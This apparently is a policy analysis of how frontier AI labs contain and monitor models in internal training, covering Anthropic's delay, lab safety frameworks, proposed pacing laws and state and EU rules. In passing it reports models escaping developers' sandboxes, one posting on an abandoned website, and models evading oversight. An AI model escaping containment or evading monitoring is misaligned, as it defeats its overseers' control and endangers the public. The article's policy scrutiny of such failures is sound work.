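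Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. A single day's price change is weak evidence of what caused it, especially for a newly listed company, but it is hard to argue from this case that investors prevent companies from being cautious.

### A delay without an accident

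Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. If that is true, the delay differs from nearly every reform at UCLA, the CDC and NASA, which came only after someone had died or nearly died.

The timing may have other explanations. Anthropic had watched OpenAI's failures and had seen its own models escape. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, was criticising Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. A new Congress was also about to take office, with AI regulation high on its agenda.

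The most encouraging explanation for the delay is that Anthropic was responding to a measurement. A few weeks earlier, it had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, even though it had narrowed that threshold in July. The narrowing might have looked like an attempt to avoid crossing it. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months before the delay, and its written policy does not seem to have required it to delay, because with rivals only a few months behind it could hardly have had clear evidence that it was alone.

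Reforms that follow an accident tend to weaken as people forget it. Anthropic's measures avoid that problem, but they lack an outside body that could punish the company for dropping them, as prosecutors and inspectors could at the University of California. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't said how much progress would be enough. If it published a standard before restarting, outsiders could judge whether the company had met it.

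### What other labs disclose

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Since September 2025 it has called for a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind has also said that whether it adopts the framework's safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt them, so all three labs have tied some of their safeguards to their rivals' behaviour. The day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

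Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons but not models that escape their developers' control, the kind of failure that Johnson attributes to Meta and others in 2026. The framework Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 did cover loss of control. One of its main criteria, that a model should lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test, is a very low bar and has little to do with sandboxes.

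METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments and some publish safety tests, but these mostly concern how released models respond to users. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so protecting the weights matters only before release. Their training environments still need containment, but the developers disclose very little about it.

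No other lab seems to have published an account of its own failures as detailed as OpenAI's of July 2026. This doesn't show that the others contained their models better, because outsiders can't tell whether a company's monitoring has eroded if it doesn't say which training runs it monitors.

### Whether one lab can bear the cost alone

Anthropic justified dropping its pause by arguing that one lab's restraint achieves little if others carry on. This argument is more convincing for some precautions than for others.

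If four labs each have a 1% chance a year of a serious containment failure, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 3.9%. If one lab halves its risk and the others change nothing, that chance falls to 3.5%. The improvement doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation, because the lab has made its own models less likely to escape.

The danger in Anthropic's argument is that a careless rival will be first to build a much more powerful system. A year-long pause by one lab could make that more likely, but good monitoring would add much less to the risk. If monitoring used 5% of a lab's computing power, and research speed depended only on computing power, the lab would lose about two and a half weeks of progress a year. Competition is therefore a fairly good reason for a lab not to pause for a year by itself, but a poor reason to leave training runs unmonitored.

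Amodei thinks an indefinite halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to slow the whole industry instead, and proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace frontier development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

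He suggests that the government could set the pace either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking them from training or deploying more capable models until their safeguards improve. Johnson reports that he prefers the second option, because it rewards companies for making their models safer, and that he would let a federal AI centre decide when a pause was necessary. Giving the centre this decision would also remove the weakness of voluntary delays, which is that the company deciding when it is safe to restart gains from restarting.

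OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between the labs. A week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked them to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Labs would promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. Lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8.

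A single number such as perplexity makes labs easier to compare, but perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous model. Pachocki allows for this by including other measurements. But he doesn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, so the commitment can't yet constrain any lab.

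### Objections to the calls for shared limits

Some critics think these proposals serve the companies that make them, because a limit on frontier development protects the companies already at the frontier. Lawfare notes that Amodei wants to exempt smaller companies and cites state laws that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups reply that such exemptions don't really free them from the burden of compliance.

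Other parts of Amodei's proposal are harder to explain as self-interest. In most cases, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports most of the legislation but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by adopting good practices, which rivals copy because job candidates and customers ask for them. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which pushes others to speed up as well, and that the best current practice is far from good enough. Amodei admits that leading the field also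 accelerates it. Leading could both spread good practices and speed up the race, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Enforcement is the more serious problem, because labs that agree to slow down need to know whether the others are complying, and much of the work happens inside companies months before a release. Embedded evaluators could help if every lab had them and the evaluators could compare what they saw. A private agreement between competitors might also conflict with competition law, which is one reason to prefer legislation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

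Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### What the law requires, and who checks

Some legal duties already exist. Most of them make companies describe their containment, without specifying how good it has to be.

| Law or code | Starts | Main duties relevant to internal containment | Who checks |
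|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights; report critical incidents within 15 days | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State office and attorney general |
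| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 | Independent auditors |
| EU code of practice | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Assess serious risks throughout a model's life; protect unreleased weights; report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

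California's law requires a company to follow its own published framework. If the company weakens the framework significantly, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, because Anthropic announced and explained the change. The law mainly prevents a company from publishing a strict policy and not following it.

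Companies can also choose which of their promises the law covers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves California's definitions to separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy. The Governance Framework is stricter in one respect, because it applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the Governance Framework covers models used only within OpenAI just "in some cases", when there is a risk that they will evade oversight.

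Many containment failures may never be reported to a regulator. California's definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and clear signs of increased catastrophic risk. A model breaking out of its sandbox and posting on an abandoned website might not qualify, although it would be a near miss like those Texas Tech failed to record before its explosion.

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. The University of California's settlement also carried a small penalty, but it was backed by sworn certificates and unannounced inspections.

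Illinois comes closest to providing such inspectors. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits' value will depend on whether auditors examine training environments and logs or only read the company's documents. Auditors at Eastern University, for example, found full compliance among professors who knew little about the safety system. The first audits are also more than a year away. At the current pace, a lab could weaken its sandbox in early 2027 and train several new models before an auditor saw the change.
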